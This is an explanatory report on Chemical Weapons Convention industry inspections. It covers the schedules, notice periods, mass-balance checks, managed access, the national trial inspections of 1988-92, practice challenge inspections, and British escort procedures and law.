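# How states prepare chemical plants and escort teams for international inspection, and what AI companies would need

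## What happens in a chemical industry inspection and who hosts it

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a treaty, in force since 29 April 1997, that bans states from developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons. It also opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague. The host country normally sends its own officials to meet the inspectors at the airport and accompany them until they leave.

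Each member state must designate a national authority, a government office that carries out the treaty at home and deals with the OPCW. The escorts may come from that office or from another agency. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security leads the escort team at most commercial plants, according to the bureau's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*.

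### Why inspectors visit commercial plants

Some chemicals are used in both weapons and ordinary products. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now a bulk raw material for plastics. A treaty that banned such chemicals outright would shut down a good part of industry, so member states keep the right to make and use them for industrial, agricultural, medical and similar purposes. In exchange, they report on the plants concerned and let inspectors in. According to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026), these checks are meant to keep the listed chemicals to permitted uses and stop anyone diverting them.

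The treaty has three lists of such chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds weapons agents and their close precursors, which have little or no peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals could serve as weapons or precursors and have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, also have a weapons history, but industry makes them in large quantities. Inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in quantity, called "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs), because of what their equipment could make. Plants whose products contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine get particular attention, since these elements also occur in nerve agents and mustard gas.

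Every year each state sends the OPCW declarations of what its relevant sites did with these chemicals, and inspectors later check the sites against them. The consolidated treaty text, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, sets lower thresholds for declaration than for inspection. A site must declare its output of a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes in a year, but that output opens it to inspection only above 200 tonnes. OCPFs also become open to inspection above 200 tonnes. For Schedule 2, the inspection threshold is 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical.

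Any one plant is rarely inspected. The OPCW picks Schedule 2 sites according to risk, and Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs by a weighted lottery. For those last two groups combined, each state's yearly limit is three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such sites therefore receives at most eight a year. British Schedule 2 sites are inspected every three or four years on average, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, while the country as a whole receives about ten inspections a year. Escorts can therefore learn from experience, while most plant staff cannot, which is much of the reason the escorts prepare the plants.

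At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors verify that the declared quantities are right, that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and especially does not make them, and that nobody has diverted Schedule 2 chemicals to weapons. At Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, the treaty's stated aims are narrower. Inspectors check that activities match the declaration and that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent, though official guides sometimes list all three aims for every site. Absence is harder to verify because no single document can prove that a plant made nothing beyond what it recorded, so inspectors have to look around.

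### One inspection, from notice to report

An inspection begins with a message from the OPCW's Director-General telling the national authority the type of inspection, the site, the inspectors' names, and when and where they will arrive. The state has one hour to acknowledge the message. The authority then alerts the plant; in Britain, it telephones at once and confirms in writing. The treaty sets the minimum notice and the maximum length of the visit, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* (2021) repeats these figures in American law.

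| Type of site | Minimum notice | Maximum inspection time |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours before arrival in the country (72 for a first inspection) | No general limit |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |
| OCPF | 120 hours before arrival at the site | 24 hours |

The host and the inspectors can agree to extend the visit. Notice can also be longer than the treaty requires. In Switzerland, it comes at least ten days before the inspectors arrive, according to *OPCW Industry Inspections* (2025), a set of training slides from SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's secretariat, and Spiez Laboratory, the federal laboratory that supplies some of the escorts. But the treaty guarantees a Schedule 2 plant only two days' notice, so a plant whose plan needs ten days would not be ready if it got only the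 minimum.

These are all routine inspections and don't imply an accusation. The American Chemical Society calls them cooperative events in which the teams check declarations rather than investigate. A state that suspects another can instead request a challenge inspection, though none ever has. The OPCW would then inspect any site the requesting state names, declared or not, with 12 hours' notice and up to 84 hours for the work.

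The inspection team, usually two to four people, lands at an airport that the state has designated as a point of entry. The escorts read the inspection mandate, which contains the Director-General's written instructions to the team. They check the inspectors' passports against the mandate and their equipment against a list of approved items, and they may exclude any equipment that does not match. The state has 12 hours from landing to get the team to the site.

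The plant's own staff open the inspection with a pre-inspection briefing (PIB), which may last up to three hours, though the UK government finds one hour usually enough. Inspectors depend on it because a declaration contains very little about how a plant works. The OPCW's *OCPF PIB Guidelines* list the topics to cover, including the site's history, layout, safety rules, products and quantities. For each plant, they add the type of reaction, whether production runs in batches or continuously, and what the vessels are made of, since some weapons chemistry calls for corrosion-resistant alloys. Production records are not part of the briefing, but the OPCW strongly advises plants to have them ready when it starts. According to the American handbook, the 24 or 96 hours allowed for the inspection begin after the briefing.

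The inspectors next propose an inspection plan and discuss it with the escorts and plant staff. A short orientation tour often follows. The team then walks through the plant, following the chemicals from the delivery of raw materials along the feed lines to the reactors, and on to storage and waste treatment. It also visits laboratories, workshops, warehouses and first-aid rooms, which help inspectors check that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent. The UK government tells Schedule 2 sites to expect interest in special detectors, air filtration and the medicines on hand. A plant that declared a mild solvent but stocked nerve-agent antidotes, for example, would be expected to explain why. Inspectors can also ask for chemical samples, but they do so only occasionally and mainly at Schedule 2 sites.

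The records check comes after the walk. For scheduled chemicals its core is a mass balance, a sum in which everything that entered the site must equal everything that left it or remains:

opening stock + production + purchases = consumption + sales + waste and losses + closing stock

Suppose a plant began the year with 4 tonnes of a chemical and made 60 more. It has to account for all 64 tonnes, for example as 50 used in its own processes, 9 sold, 1 lost as waste and 4 still in the tank. If the delivery notes for the 9 tonnes are missing, the records account for only 55, even if the sale took place. Inspectors therefore check production logs, invoices, stock counts and the company's accounting software, going back three calendar years at Schedule 1 and 2 sites and one year elsewhere. At an OCPF they confirm only the total amount produced. The treaty leaves access to records at Schedule 3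 sites and OCPFs to agreement between the inspectors and the host state, but British guidance treats it as an ordinary part of the visit.

After the inspection ends, the team has up to 24 hours to write its preliminary findings and review them with the escorts and plant staff, who can point out mistakes and sensitive details. The lead inspector signs the findings and the state's representative countersigns them. Under the treaty, the countersignature only acknowledges the contents. There is no pass or fail grade. A final report usually follows from The Hague within about two weeks, and the state can attach comments.

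### What each party may and may not do

The state is legally the host. The Swiss slides group the plant's representatives with the escort team as the "inspected State Party", opposite the inspection team.

Inspectors choose which items to inspect and have a general right of unimpeded access to the site, although the rules for each type of site narrow that right. They may interview any member of staff in the presence of the host state's representatives, read the records they consider relevant and contact their headquarters in The Hague whenever they like. They may not operate equipment. They must ask the host's people to take any photographs, and also any samples unless both sides have agreed otherwise in advance. They may request only the information the inspection requires and must not record unrelated information they happen to learn.

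Escorts may observe everything the inspectors do, keep duplicate samples and obtain copies of the data the team gathers. An escort who thinks a question is irrelevant may object, and if the lead inspector insists, the question goes to the host in writing. Inspectors can note a refusal in the part of their report on cooperation. Escorts may not delay or hinder the team. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the part of the treaty that governs inspections, the state can object to individual inspectors in advance but cannot have them removed from a team after notice of the inspection has arrived.

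Singapore Customs' *OPCW Inspection Process* describes the escorts as intermediaries who protect the plant's confidential information. They also represent a government that wants a clean report, so they will sometimes have to press a reluctant manager to show the inspectors more.

Site staff give the briefing, guide the visitors, explain the processes, find the records and, where possible, run any operation the inspectors ask to see. Since the treaty binds states, a company's duties come from national law. In Britain a firm that keeps inadequate records or refuses sufficient access risks prosecution. An American firm can withhold consent, and the escort team then seeks a warrant.

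### Managed access and uncertainties

A plant may have trade secrets near the equipment that inspectors need to see. Managed access lets inspectors check what they must while the host shields what is unrelated. The host can clear papers from desks, cover machines, log off computers or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. Under random selective access, the inspectors pick a certain number of buildings or files from a larger set, so the host reveals less but cannot steer them towards harmless ones.

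The treaty lists these measures in its chapter on challenge inspections, and its rules for routine inspections also use them, for instance at OCPFs. A host that covers a machine has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the machine serves no forbidden purpose, perhaps by lifting a corner of the cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The UK government advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use arouses suspicion and brings more requests for information. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that companies are responsible for identifying their own secrets, and that escorts will not treat anything as confidential business information unless the company has pointed it out to them. Someone at the plant therefore has to identify the secrets before the inspectors arrive.

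Inspectors can record an "uncertainty", a formal finding that they could not confirm compliance, when missing or withheld records prevent a mass balance or when they see too little of the site to verify that it has no Schedule 1 chemicals. This is the most serious marking the UK government describes. For an undeclared plant or badly wrong quantities, inspectors record an "issue requiring further attention", which the company and the national authority have to resolve. They note a wrong address or production range under "gather further information", and the plant usually corrects it in its next declaration.

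The Director-General then asks the state for clarification. If the doubt remains, he informs the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states that deals with compliance. Uncertainties are very rare, but according to the British account, they suggest to every other member that the state is in breach. An uncertainty doesn't prove a breach, since a lawful plant could receive one by losing its sales records. Much of the help that governments give plants is meant to prevent this.

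### Four kinds of preparation

The cheapest help is written guidance, such as the British and American handbooks and the OPCW's model outlines for the briefing, which cover OCPFs and, in the *Schedule 2 PIB Guidelines*, Schedule 2 sites. On a preparatory visit, national officials help one site get ready without staging an inspection. In India, for example, an advance team of escort officers from the national authority, NACWC, travels to the plant and helps its staff prepare the briefing. Courses, such as the Swiss one, teach companies or officials the rules and the procedure separately from any real inspection. In a mock inspection, people play the inspectors, and the site and the escorts respond as they would in a real one.

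A training course can include some rehearsal. At an OPCW course in Kuala Lumpur, regulators and company representatives worked through procedures modelled on real inspections, from the review of declarations to coordination on site, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*. The course did not test whether any particular plant was ready.

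Each kind of preparation can expose different faults. A manager can learn from a handbook to have three years of sales records at hand, and a visiting official can ask for them and discover that one year is missing. Neither the handbook nor the visit will show how a shift supervisor responds when a stranger asks about an unlabelled drum. Somebody has to ask him to find out whether he answers the question, guesses, or starts to explain a customer's secret process.

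Official texts make it easy to confuse preparatory visits with rehearsals. Singapore Customs' *Notification Period* describes officers visiting a facility in advance "to assist the facility operator in preparing", which could sound like a drill. Counting every such phrase as a rehearsal would credit states with far more practice than their documents support. The British government has run practice challenge inspections with the OPCW, which are full rehearsals, but for routine inspections it offers companies a preliminary visit and advice once the notice arrives.

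## Trial inspections during the negotiations and practice challenge inspections since

States held full rehearsals of inspections before the CWC was finished. Diplomats negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a body of 40 states, and called their unfinished draft the "rolling text". According to Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, they agreed on its structure in 1984. By 1988 the draft contained detailed rules for inspecting chemical plants, and that summer the negotiating committee proposed that interested states test them at home. In these national trial inspections, a state's own people played the international inspectors at one of its plants. Sweden supplied a common list of headings for the reports, from the inspectors' mandate to the effect on production, so that negotiators could compare results.

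In March 1989 Pierre Morel, the French official who chaired the talks, named six states that had recently held trial inspections: the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil. Up to 15 more were planning them, according to Lewis's New York Times article *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (1989). Morel's list omitted West Germany, which had held a trial on 9 February. Reports of trials kept arriving until negotiators finished the treaty text in 1992. The Conference on Disarmament (1990) received them from Egypt, France, Yugoslavia, India, Canada and Austria. Its *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) adds trials by Iran, New Zealand and Spain, and the third and fourth American trials. The 1992 report of the same title adds a second Swiss trial and an Australian one.

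### Five trials at working plants

The Conference on Disarmament (1989) published four of the early reports in full in a single volume, and Egypt's followed in January 1990. All five trials concerned multi-purpose plants, which are hard to check because they switch the same equipment from one product to another.

| State | Plant | People playing the inspectors | Length of inspection | Earlier visit by the inspectors |
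|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Unit in a large chemical complex | Five, acting for a mock authority of government experts | One day | 16 days before |
| United States | Akzo flame-retardant plant | Four officials and two Akzo engineers | Two and a half days | Two and a half months before |
| France | Unit in a workshop on a large site | Three chemistry specialists, one from the company that owned the plant | Two days | Yes, with several preparatory meetings |
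| Belgium | Plant making no listed chemicals | Two scientists, with a diplomat observing | One day | None |
| Egypt | Unit of a state-owned company | Three officials and two company managers | One and a half days | Half a day |

The American trial took place in February 1989 at Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia, where Akzo Chemicals made dimethyl methylphosphonate (DMMP), a flame retardant on Schedule 2. Akzo had volunteered, and after the two sides fixed the date three weeks ahead, it adjusted its schedule so that it would be making DMMP when the inspectors came. Two of the inspectors calculated the previous year's output in two ways. They traced the main raw material through receipts, stocks and shipments, which took about three hours, and went through the reactor's daily logs, which took eight. If a firm had altered only its shipping papers, the two totals would have disagreed. At Akzo the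 results matched the declaration to within the 1 per cent error of the weighing equipment. Other inspectors measured the vessels, took samples of products, waste water and soil, and wiped pumps, walls and beams to test for residues of earlier production.

The inspectors found four discrepancies and accepted the explanation for each. Akzo had started a batch in one year and finished it in the next, so the mass balance did not add up. It had declared its capacity from average production rates, when the inspectors expected the maximum. Some equipment differed from the engineering diagrams, and staff used some safety procedures for toxic materials that nobody had mentioned at the opening conference. All four are ordinary at a working plant, but an outsider could mistake any of them for concealment, especially if the manager on duty had no explanation ready.

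American officials worried more about cheating that the inspectors could not have detected. A company could run an extra batch "off the books", with logs showing the reactor idle or making something else. With more effort, it could keep two complete sets of records, one real and one false. The officials told the Conference on Disarmament that visits alone could not show that a plant had declared the right quantities. They proposed simple tamper-indicating instruments that would record temperature, flow or chemical composition between visits. The final treaty does not provide for such instruments at Schedule 2 plants. The Americans also wanted at least six inspectors, working in pairs on equipment, records and samples, and three to five days on site. The treaty's limit of 96 hours falls within that range, though today's teams are usually smaller. The exercise cost about $100,000, including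 more than a year of planning. Akzo's share was about $10,000, mostly for its managers' time.

In France, the plant's managers diverted a small amount of an intermediate, a chemical made on the way to the final product, so that the inspectors would have something to find. The inspectors had 14 months of figures on stocks and movements and knew how much material each stage of the process should consume. To check the averages, they also needed the plant's monthly returns for several years. They found the diversion, and the plant's representative explained it as an undeclared sale to meet market demand. The French team judged the diversion fairly easy to detect despite the small quantities, but warned that inspectors might miss systematic diversion backed by a parallel set of accounts. The team had not examined whether a company could secretly make a chemical elsewhere on the same site.

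Plant staff were supposed to take samples at agreed points, but the laboratory had not set aside time to analyze them and could not produce results in time. The inspectors relied on air samples instead, which one inspector took to an outside laboratory, and the results came back after the inspection was over. France proposed that the future inspectorate should have mobile laboratories and that a plant's own laboratory should be able to deliver results within 24 hours. Preparing for the two-day inspection took the workshop's supervisors the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's work.

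Under the French secrecy rules, inspectors wrote in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant collected every evening, and a plant representative had to check any communication with the outside world first. France wanted to keep many of these rules, including one that site documents stay at the plant between inspections, in a locked container that opened only with two keys. The treaty did not adopt the limits on communication.

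West German experts were more confident about records. They thought that a large chemical business's papers depend on each other in so many ways that significant manipulation was virtually impossible, though they did not extend this to small firms or isolated units. West Germany's inspectors could read delivery papers, computer lists and parts of the plant's diary, with the names of suppliers and customers covered but the countries of destination visible. They also mixed their individual samples into one and tested it for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds. According to the managers, none of the samples should have contained any of these, so a positive result would have pointed to something undeclared. The tests gave no sign of Schedule 1 chemicals.

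The Germans and the Americans looked at similar kinds of records and disagreed about how easily a company could falsify them. Their trials can't settle the disagreement, because nobody at either plant tried to falsify any records. The French diversion is better evidence, but it was a single small irregularity and did not involve false accounts.

Belgium tested a kind of inspection that the draft treaty did not yet cover, at a plant that made no listed chemicals and had declared nothing. The plant received five days' notice, which is now the treaty's minimum for OCPF inspections, the nearest equivalent today. The documents were in Dutch and full of abbreviations and code numbers. Searching the stock computer for a forbidden chemical was useless, because the system listed chemicals by code and would report even a nonsense code as "not present". Checking the whole warehouse by hand would have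 been virtually impossible in the time available. The samples went to a laboratory 20 kilometres away, where an inspector was not always present, and the Belgian team noted that an operator could in theory make a computerised instrument display the result for another substance. The team recommended that at least one inspector be fluent in the plant's language, that at least one be a trained analytical chemist, and that inspectors divide each sample into three so that another laboratory could repeat a disputed analysis.

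Egypt's inspectors compared their calculations with the measured quantities and found half a tonne of toluene missing. The causes were harmless: the reaction never runs to completion, which accounted for a loss of 8.9 per cent, and another 1.1 per cent was lost during neutralisation and transfer. Egypt asked the Conference on Disarmament to discuss how inspectors could know what a multi-purpose unit had made between visits, other than by checking the mass balance at the next one. The American proposal for instruments was one answer to that question.

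### Escorts were mostly missing

These trials prepared plants and negotiators better than they prepared escorts. The Americans left notification, transport and escort arrangements out of the Akzo trial to keep it simple, and the plant's own staff accompanied the inspectors. Akzo also lent the inspectors their sampling and safety equipment, so nobody practised checking a foreign team's equipment against an approved list. In France, three of the company's managers played the role of the national authority, and in Belgium, plant staff escorted the inspectors.

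That check caused trouble once real inspections began in 1997. *Still Rudderless*, Smithson's 1999 essay on the treaty's first two years, describes an early inspection in the United States where the inspectors had brought the wrong electrical adapter. Their American hosts would not lend them the right one or let them buy it at a nearby shop, on the grounds that it would not be approved equipment. On another occasion, officials turned back equipment because the label on its seals did not match the name on the list.

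Smithson attributes this to a combative mood and notes that some American officials apparently called their escort procedures "rules of engagement". Lack of experience does not explain it, since American officials had been inspecting and hosting inspections under other arms control agreements for about a decade. A rehearsal might not have changed the mood, but the question of the adapter could have come up then, before an international team needed an answer. Both sides later admitted mistakes, and the Americans did lend equipment in some subsequent inspections.

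### What the trials taught about secrets

Nearly every trial report deals with confidential information, and by 1991 outsiders had enough reports to compare. Greco (1991) compared them in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the Istituto Affari Internazionali in Rome. Several reports had found that inspectors, officials and plant staff settled disputes over secrets quickly when they cooperated. Greco took this as a reason to choose plants by a politically neutral method such as random selection, because staff at a plant that another state had singled out would be less inclined to cooperate.

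Another way to protect secrets was to write a detailed agreement for each plant in advance. It could state which documents inspectors might read and which had to stay on the premises, and take account of what was sensitive at that site. The chemical industry liked the idea, but negotiating so many agreements would be costly, and Sweden proposed doing without them. Greco pointed out that the general rules on secrecy would then have to be more detailed. But the inspectorate would no longer have to store detailed information about every plant at its headquarters, where it might leak.

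Greco also described two methods for sites where the host had more to hide. One was managed access, which Britain had tested at four military sites, with the places to be inspected chosen at random. The British concluded that inspectors could do their work without learning secrets, even where nuclear weapons were stored. The other was a step-by-step approach that East Germany had proposed and the United States had tested in two trials. Inspectors would begin with the least intrusive checks and go further only if the results left doubts. Both methods require an inspection plan that can change during the visit, and therefore escorts who can negotiate on the spot.

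The trials did not convince everyone. Greco reports that by 1991 parts of the American administration wanted a limited right to refuse challenge inspections because they feared losing military secrets, and that some developing countries had similar objections. The British trials showed that a government could protect secrets at its own sites from its own inspectors, so a government that distrusted foreign inspectors could accept those results and still object.

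### Practice challenge inspections

Unlike a routine inspection, a challenge inspection begins with an accusation. The United States proposed the idea in 1984, with inspections allowed at any time and place and no right of refusal. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, recalled in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that the idea's inventors had seen such inspections as a dramatic last resort with a high political profile. In 1986 Britain proposed that a state with legitimate security concerns could, in exceptional cases, offer other ways of proving its innocence. In 1988 it began testing this approach at its own military sites.

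The Ministry of Defence held its first two exercises at ammunition depots and described both in a report to the Conference on Disarmament. The first depot, used in October 1988, covered about 20 square kilometres and had more than 200 storage buildings. Four people played inspectors, one represented the accusing state and four formed the reception team, which did the work of escorts. For the second exercise, in March 1989, the ministry chose a much smaller depot but doubled the reception team to eight and added an explosives safety adviser. The depot also received written procedures and guidance for its staff. Before the inspectors came, the depot briefed everyone on the purpose of the exercise, covered sensitive displays and discussed tactics with the reception team.

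The inspectors showed more suspicion than those in the routine trials. In the second exercise, they put seals on all the gates before accepting the hosts' offer of a tour. They chose buildings and ammunition at random, took soil samples and compared the drains with a plan of the site. The reception team answered openly but gave only the information the inspectors needed to judge whether the site complied with the treaty. The inspectors thought this was enough to do their job.

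Much of what these exercises tested does not arise in a routine inspection, where both sides already know which plant and which chemicals are in question. In a challenge inspection, the accusing state has to define the site. The British found that a name alone would lead to arguments about access, and recommended adding a description and map coordinates. They also concluded that a depot could ship out considerable quantities of ammunition within 48 hours, so an advance party might have to seal the site. The treaty gives less notice, 12 hours, but the team's journey from the airport to the site adds to that time.

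The hosts also had to show that a given shell was not a chemical weapon. The available methods all had drawbacks:

- A handbook of weapon markings proves little and may be classified.
- A portable X-ray machine can show that a shell contains liquid but may miss certain powders, and it may reveal secret details of the design.
- Firing the shell requires a suitable range.
- Cutting it open with a small explosive charge is dangerous and requires a licensed demolition area.

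An escort who has never thought about this would have to choose between a security breach and appearing to refuse, while the accuser's observer watches. Rehearsing therefore seems more important here than for a records check, where a written list of documents already gives a plant much of the preparation it needs.

These exercises also helped shape the rules. The British report suggested many of the measures the treaty now lists under managed access, and it already recommended covering as little as possible.

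The exercises were less of a surprise than a real challenge inspection would be, because officials had visited possible sites beforehand and the second depot had time to prepare. Neither depot held anything especially secret, so the organisers declared some areas "sensitive" for the exercise. An escort who guards an imaginary secret learns the procedure, but probably yields to inspectors more easily than one who would be held responsible for a real leak. The British said they needed trials at more sensitive sites before reaching firm conclusions.

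Other governments soon ran their own trials. In 1990 the Soviet Union, both German states, the Netherlands, Czechoslovakia, France and Britain sent the Conference on Disarmament reports on trial challenge inspections, some at military sites and some at chemical plants. States then began to hold joint inspections. The Conference's 1991 list contains a report by Germany and Britain on two joint practice challenge inspections. Canada and the Netherlands reported on one, as did Poland and the Soviet Union. A joint exercise brings in officials from a second state, which partly answers the objection that a government had only ever protected its secrets from its own people.

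In 1999 Smithson called the challenge inspection untested, and no state has requested one since. Inspectors and escorts can therefore get experience of challenge inspections only through exercises, such as those Britain has held with the OPCW. At their first review conference in 2003, the OPCW's members asked it to maintain a high standard of readiness for a challenge inspection and report any problems. The Director-General was still reporting under that request in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

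### How much volunteers could prove

Trials like these are better at showing that a rule fails than that it works. The French plant was willing and knew the dates in advance, but its laboratory still could not deliver results in time. A rule that relied on plant laboratories would presumably do worse at a plant with two days' notice or something to hide. Similarly, the Belgian stock computer would be no more informative if its owner were dishonest.

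The inspectors' successes may have been due to favourable conditions. Governments chose the plants, or companies volunteered them, and in most cases the company knew the date well in advance. Two of the six inspectors at Akzo worked for the company, and one of the five in Egypt was the production manager of the unit he was inspecting. Such people know where to find the records and have little reason to look for anything that would embarrass their employer. The Americans planted no irregularities for the inspectors to find. The French report acknowledged that the atmosphere of a trial "by no means corresponds to that of a real inspection".

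The French diversion was the only test of detection in the five plant trials, and the inspectors found it. But a method that catches such diversions only half the time would also have an even chance of passing a single test. It would have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding hidden diversions at all of ten plants, so ten successes out of ten would be strong evidence that the inspectors' method was better than that. A convincing series would also have to include plants with nothing to hide, without the inspectors knowing which they were, and some of the plants with diversions would have to falsify their accounts. Such a series would have been expensive, since Akzo's trial alone cost $100,000, and a company that agreed to falsify its accounts would have had to trust the inspectors not to reveal how it did so.

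The trials did not need to meet that standard to prepare hosts. According to the French report, its trial showed several ministries and the chemical manufacturers what the treaty would mean in practice. A company doesn't need hostile inspectors to find out whether its drawings match its equipment, or whether a manager can explain a batch that runs over the new year. Akzo discovered both problems even though two of its own engineers were on the team.

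## United Kingdom: preliminary visits and a three-person escort team

The British government prepares plants for routine inspections through visits and written advice, and does not ask companies to hold rehearsals. The approach dates from 1995, when the government consulted on a draft Chemical Weapons Act and heard that industry would need help with declarations and inspections. Lord Fraser of Carmyllie, who presented the bill to the House of Lords, promised that his department would help the sites that inspectors visited, according to Hansard (1996), the official record of parliamentary debates.

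The national authority, now part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Few of them run plants that inspectors might visit. In 2025, nine declared Schedule 2 activities, none declared Schedule 3 production, and 66 declared that they made unlisted organic chemicals in large quantities.

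### Which plants get a visit

Officials make a preliminary visit to every newly declared Schedule 2 site whose past or planned activity exceeds the declaration threshold, and to Schedule 3 sites that exceed 200 tonnes. They explain the declaration, the inspection and the company's legal duties to managers and other staff. An OCPF can ask for the same visit after notice of an inspection arrives. Waiting until then is practical for an OCPF, which gets five days' notice, but hardly for a Schedule 2 site, which gets 48 hours.

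But OCPFs receive most of the inspections, as the department's figures show:

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that made a declaration in 2025 | 9 | 0 | 66 |
| Inspections, 2015 to 2025 | 11 | 0 | 47 |
| Preliminary visit | When newly declared | When above 200 tonnes | On request, after notice |

About four out of five inspections of British industry were therefore at a type of site that officials do not routinely visit. The policy may once have been broader. The Department of Trade and Industry's *An Inspector Calls!* (2001), a leaflet for companies, promised visits to "all declared sites that can expect an early inspection". No British OCPF was inspected until 2003.

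There is a reasonable case for the narrower policy. Visiting all 66 organisations in advance would take a lot of a small office's time, and most of them would wait many years for an inspection. Advice is also lost as staff leave. An OCPF that asks for a visit in the last five days before an inspection at least gets advice for the people who will meet the inspectors, though by then it is too late to start a record it should have kept all year.

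### What the guide asks a plant to get ready

Sites that officials have not visited depend mainly on the written guide. In it, the UK government advises every declared site to appoint a liaison officer to coordinate preparations and act as the contact during the inspection. It also advises sites to keep a contingency plan, so that staff know what to expect and so that people who understand the plant and its records are available. Sites get two days' notice, so a plan that relies on one production manager will fail if he is on holiday.

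The guide has separate checklists for Schedule 2 sites, Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. For the opening briefing, all three call for organisation charts showing the people inspectors will meet, a list of every plant on the site with its approximate yearly output, and a list of any scheduled chemicals that the site holds but has not declared. A small undeclared stock may be lawful, but inspectors who find it before being told about it will want to know why nobody mentioned it.

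The records on the lists include production figures, purchases of raw materials, dispatches, waste disposal and the periods when the plant stood idle or under maintenance. Schedule 2 and 3 sites should add sales, imports and exports. Several of these records can be checked against each other. If a reactor's log shows it idle in March but the site used its normal amount of raw material, the difference will need an explanation. It could indicate an "off the books" batch, which American officials had worried about in 1989.

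Inspectors also want proof of the site's ownership and address, for which a telephone bill may be enough. It helps to have this ready because wrong names and addresses are among the most common discrepancies, particularly at OCPFs and on first inspections. Staff should also know the temperature and pressure ranges of each process, the number and capacity of corrosion-resistant reactors, and the name of the nearest hospital.

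The inspectors need a lockable room, which they seal whenever they leave it, including overnight. If someone has to enter because of a fire or a security problem, the site must call the escort team leader, whatever the hour. The escorts would like their own room nearby. The government also asks the plant to provide lunch, on the grounds that inspectors who stay on site finish sooner.

Sampling takes more arranging because it usually adds two inspectors to the team, and they need about 20 square metres of laboratory space with power, water and preferably a fume cupboard. Some of their equipment may have to run all night. One British OCPF inspection included sampling in each of 2024 and 2025, so an OCPF's operator should know in advance which laboratory it would offer.

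All this concerns documents, rooms and facts. The checklists contain no sample questions, and the government does not suggest that staff practise answering any.

British advice on protecting confidential information has hardly changed since 2001. It still warns that routine use of managed access arouses suspicion, so the guide asks companies to identify in advance any confidential information that is irrelevant to the inspection and to raise their concerns at the briefing. Companies that have not done this will be tempted to cover everything, which the government is trying to prevent.

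### From the airport to the signed report

The escort team usually consists of two officials from the department and a technical adviser from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory at Porton Down, which works on protection against chemical weapons. After the escorts check the inspection mandate at the airport, the technical adviser and one inspector open the sealed equipment bags, check the contents and may reseal the bags for the journey. Sampling equipment goes directly to the plant, where the escorts check it.

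Before setting off, the escorts tell the inspectors about anything the plant has raised, such as safety rules or the days certain staff are available. They also tell the plant when the group will arrive.

At the plant, the escorts must make sure that the inspectors get everything they legitimately need and stay within the limits of the treaty, while protecting the company's secrets and keeping disruption low. On the company's behalf, they ask the inspectors to clarify requests. They also help staff find the information and advise on managed access. Protecting the company can conflict with helping the inspectors. An escort who objects to every awkward question protects the company briefly but may leave the inspectors without what they need to confirm compliance.

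According to the 2001 leaflet, someone from the site and someone from the national authority accompany the inspectors whenever they leave their room. On a large site, the inspectors may split into two groups. Three escorts can cover both groups, but the team has only one technical adviser, so plant staff with the other group may have to explain their chemistry without a government specialist.

Before anyone signs the preliminary findings, the plant has to agree on their confidentiality marking, which determines how the OPCW stores and handles them. The government recommends using the marking on the site's declaration. After the signing, the escorts check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the plant's consent. They then accompany the team back to the airport. The authority and the plant later compare the final report with the preliminary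 version.

### The law behind the escorts

The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* allows a minister to issue a written authorisation for each inspection, which gives the inspectors their right of entry in British law. The authorisation names the inspectors and the head of the escort team and describes the area they may enter. Anyone who occupies the premises can ask an escort to show a copy. The escorts can call on the police, who may use reasonable force. Nobody can bring court proceedings to stop or delay an inspection.

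It is an offence, punishable by a fine, to refuse an escort's request without reasonable excuse or to wilfully obstruct the inspectors or escorts. The offence is in section 26 of the Act, although the government's guide cites section 25, which grants the right of entry.

Under section 22 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the minister can serve a notice requiring a company to supply information or keep specified records. A company that fails to do so without reasonable excuse can be fined, and a person who knowingly gives false information in reply can go to prison for up to two years.

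Lying to an inspector during the visit is not a separate offence. In December 1995, the Labour MP Harry Cohen proposed an amendment to make it one. The minister, Phillip Oppenheim, replied that a plant worker might know little about the treaty, might be confused by a foreign inspector, and might want to protect commercial secrets (Hansard, 1995). He added that the government could still prosecute serious deception, which might count as obstruction. Cohen objected that false answers could use up the inspectors' limited time and that his amendment covered only people who knew their answers were false, but he withdrew it.

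Oppenheim's worker is a good reason to prepare other staff as well as managers. A worker who doesn't know that managed access lets the plant protect its secrets may think he must either give a secret away or lie. If he has been told, he can say to the inspector that the matter is confidential and fetch the liaison officer.

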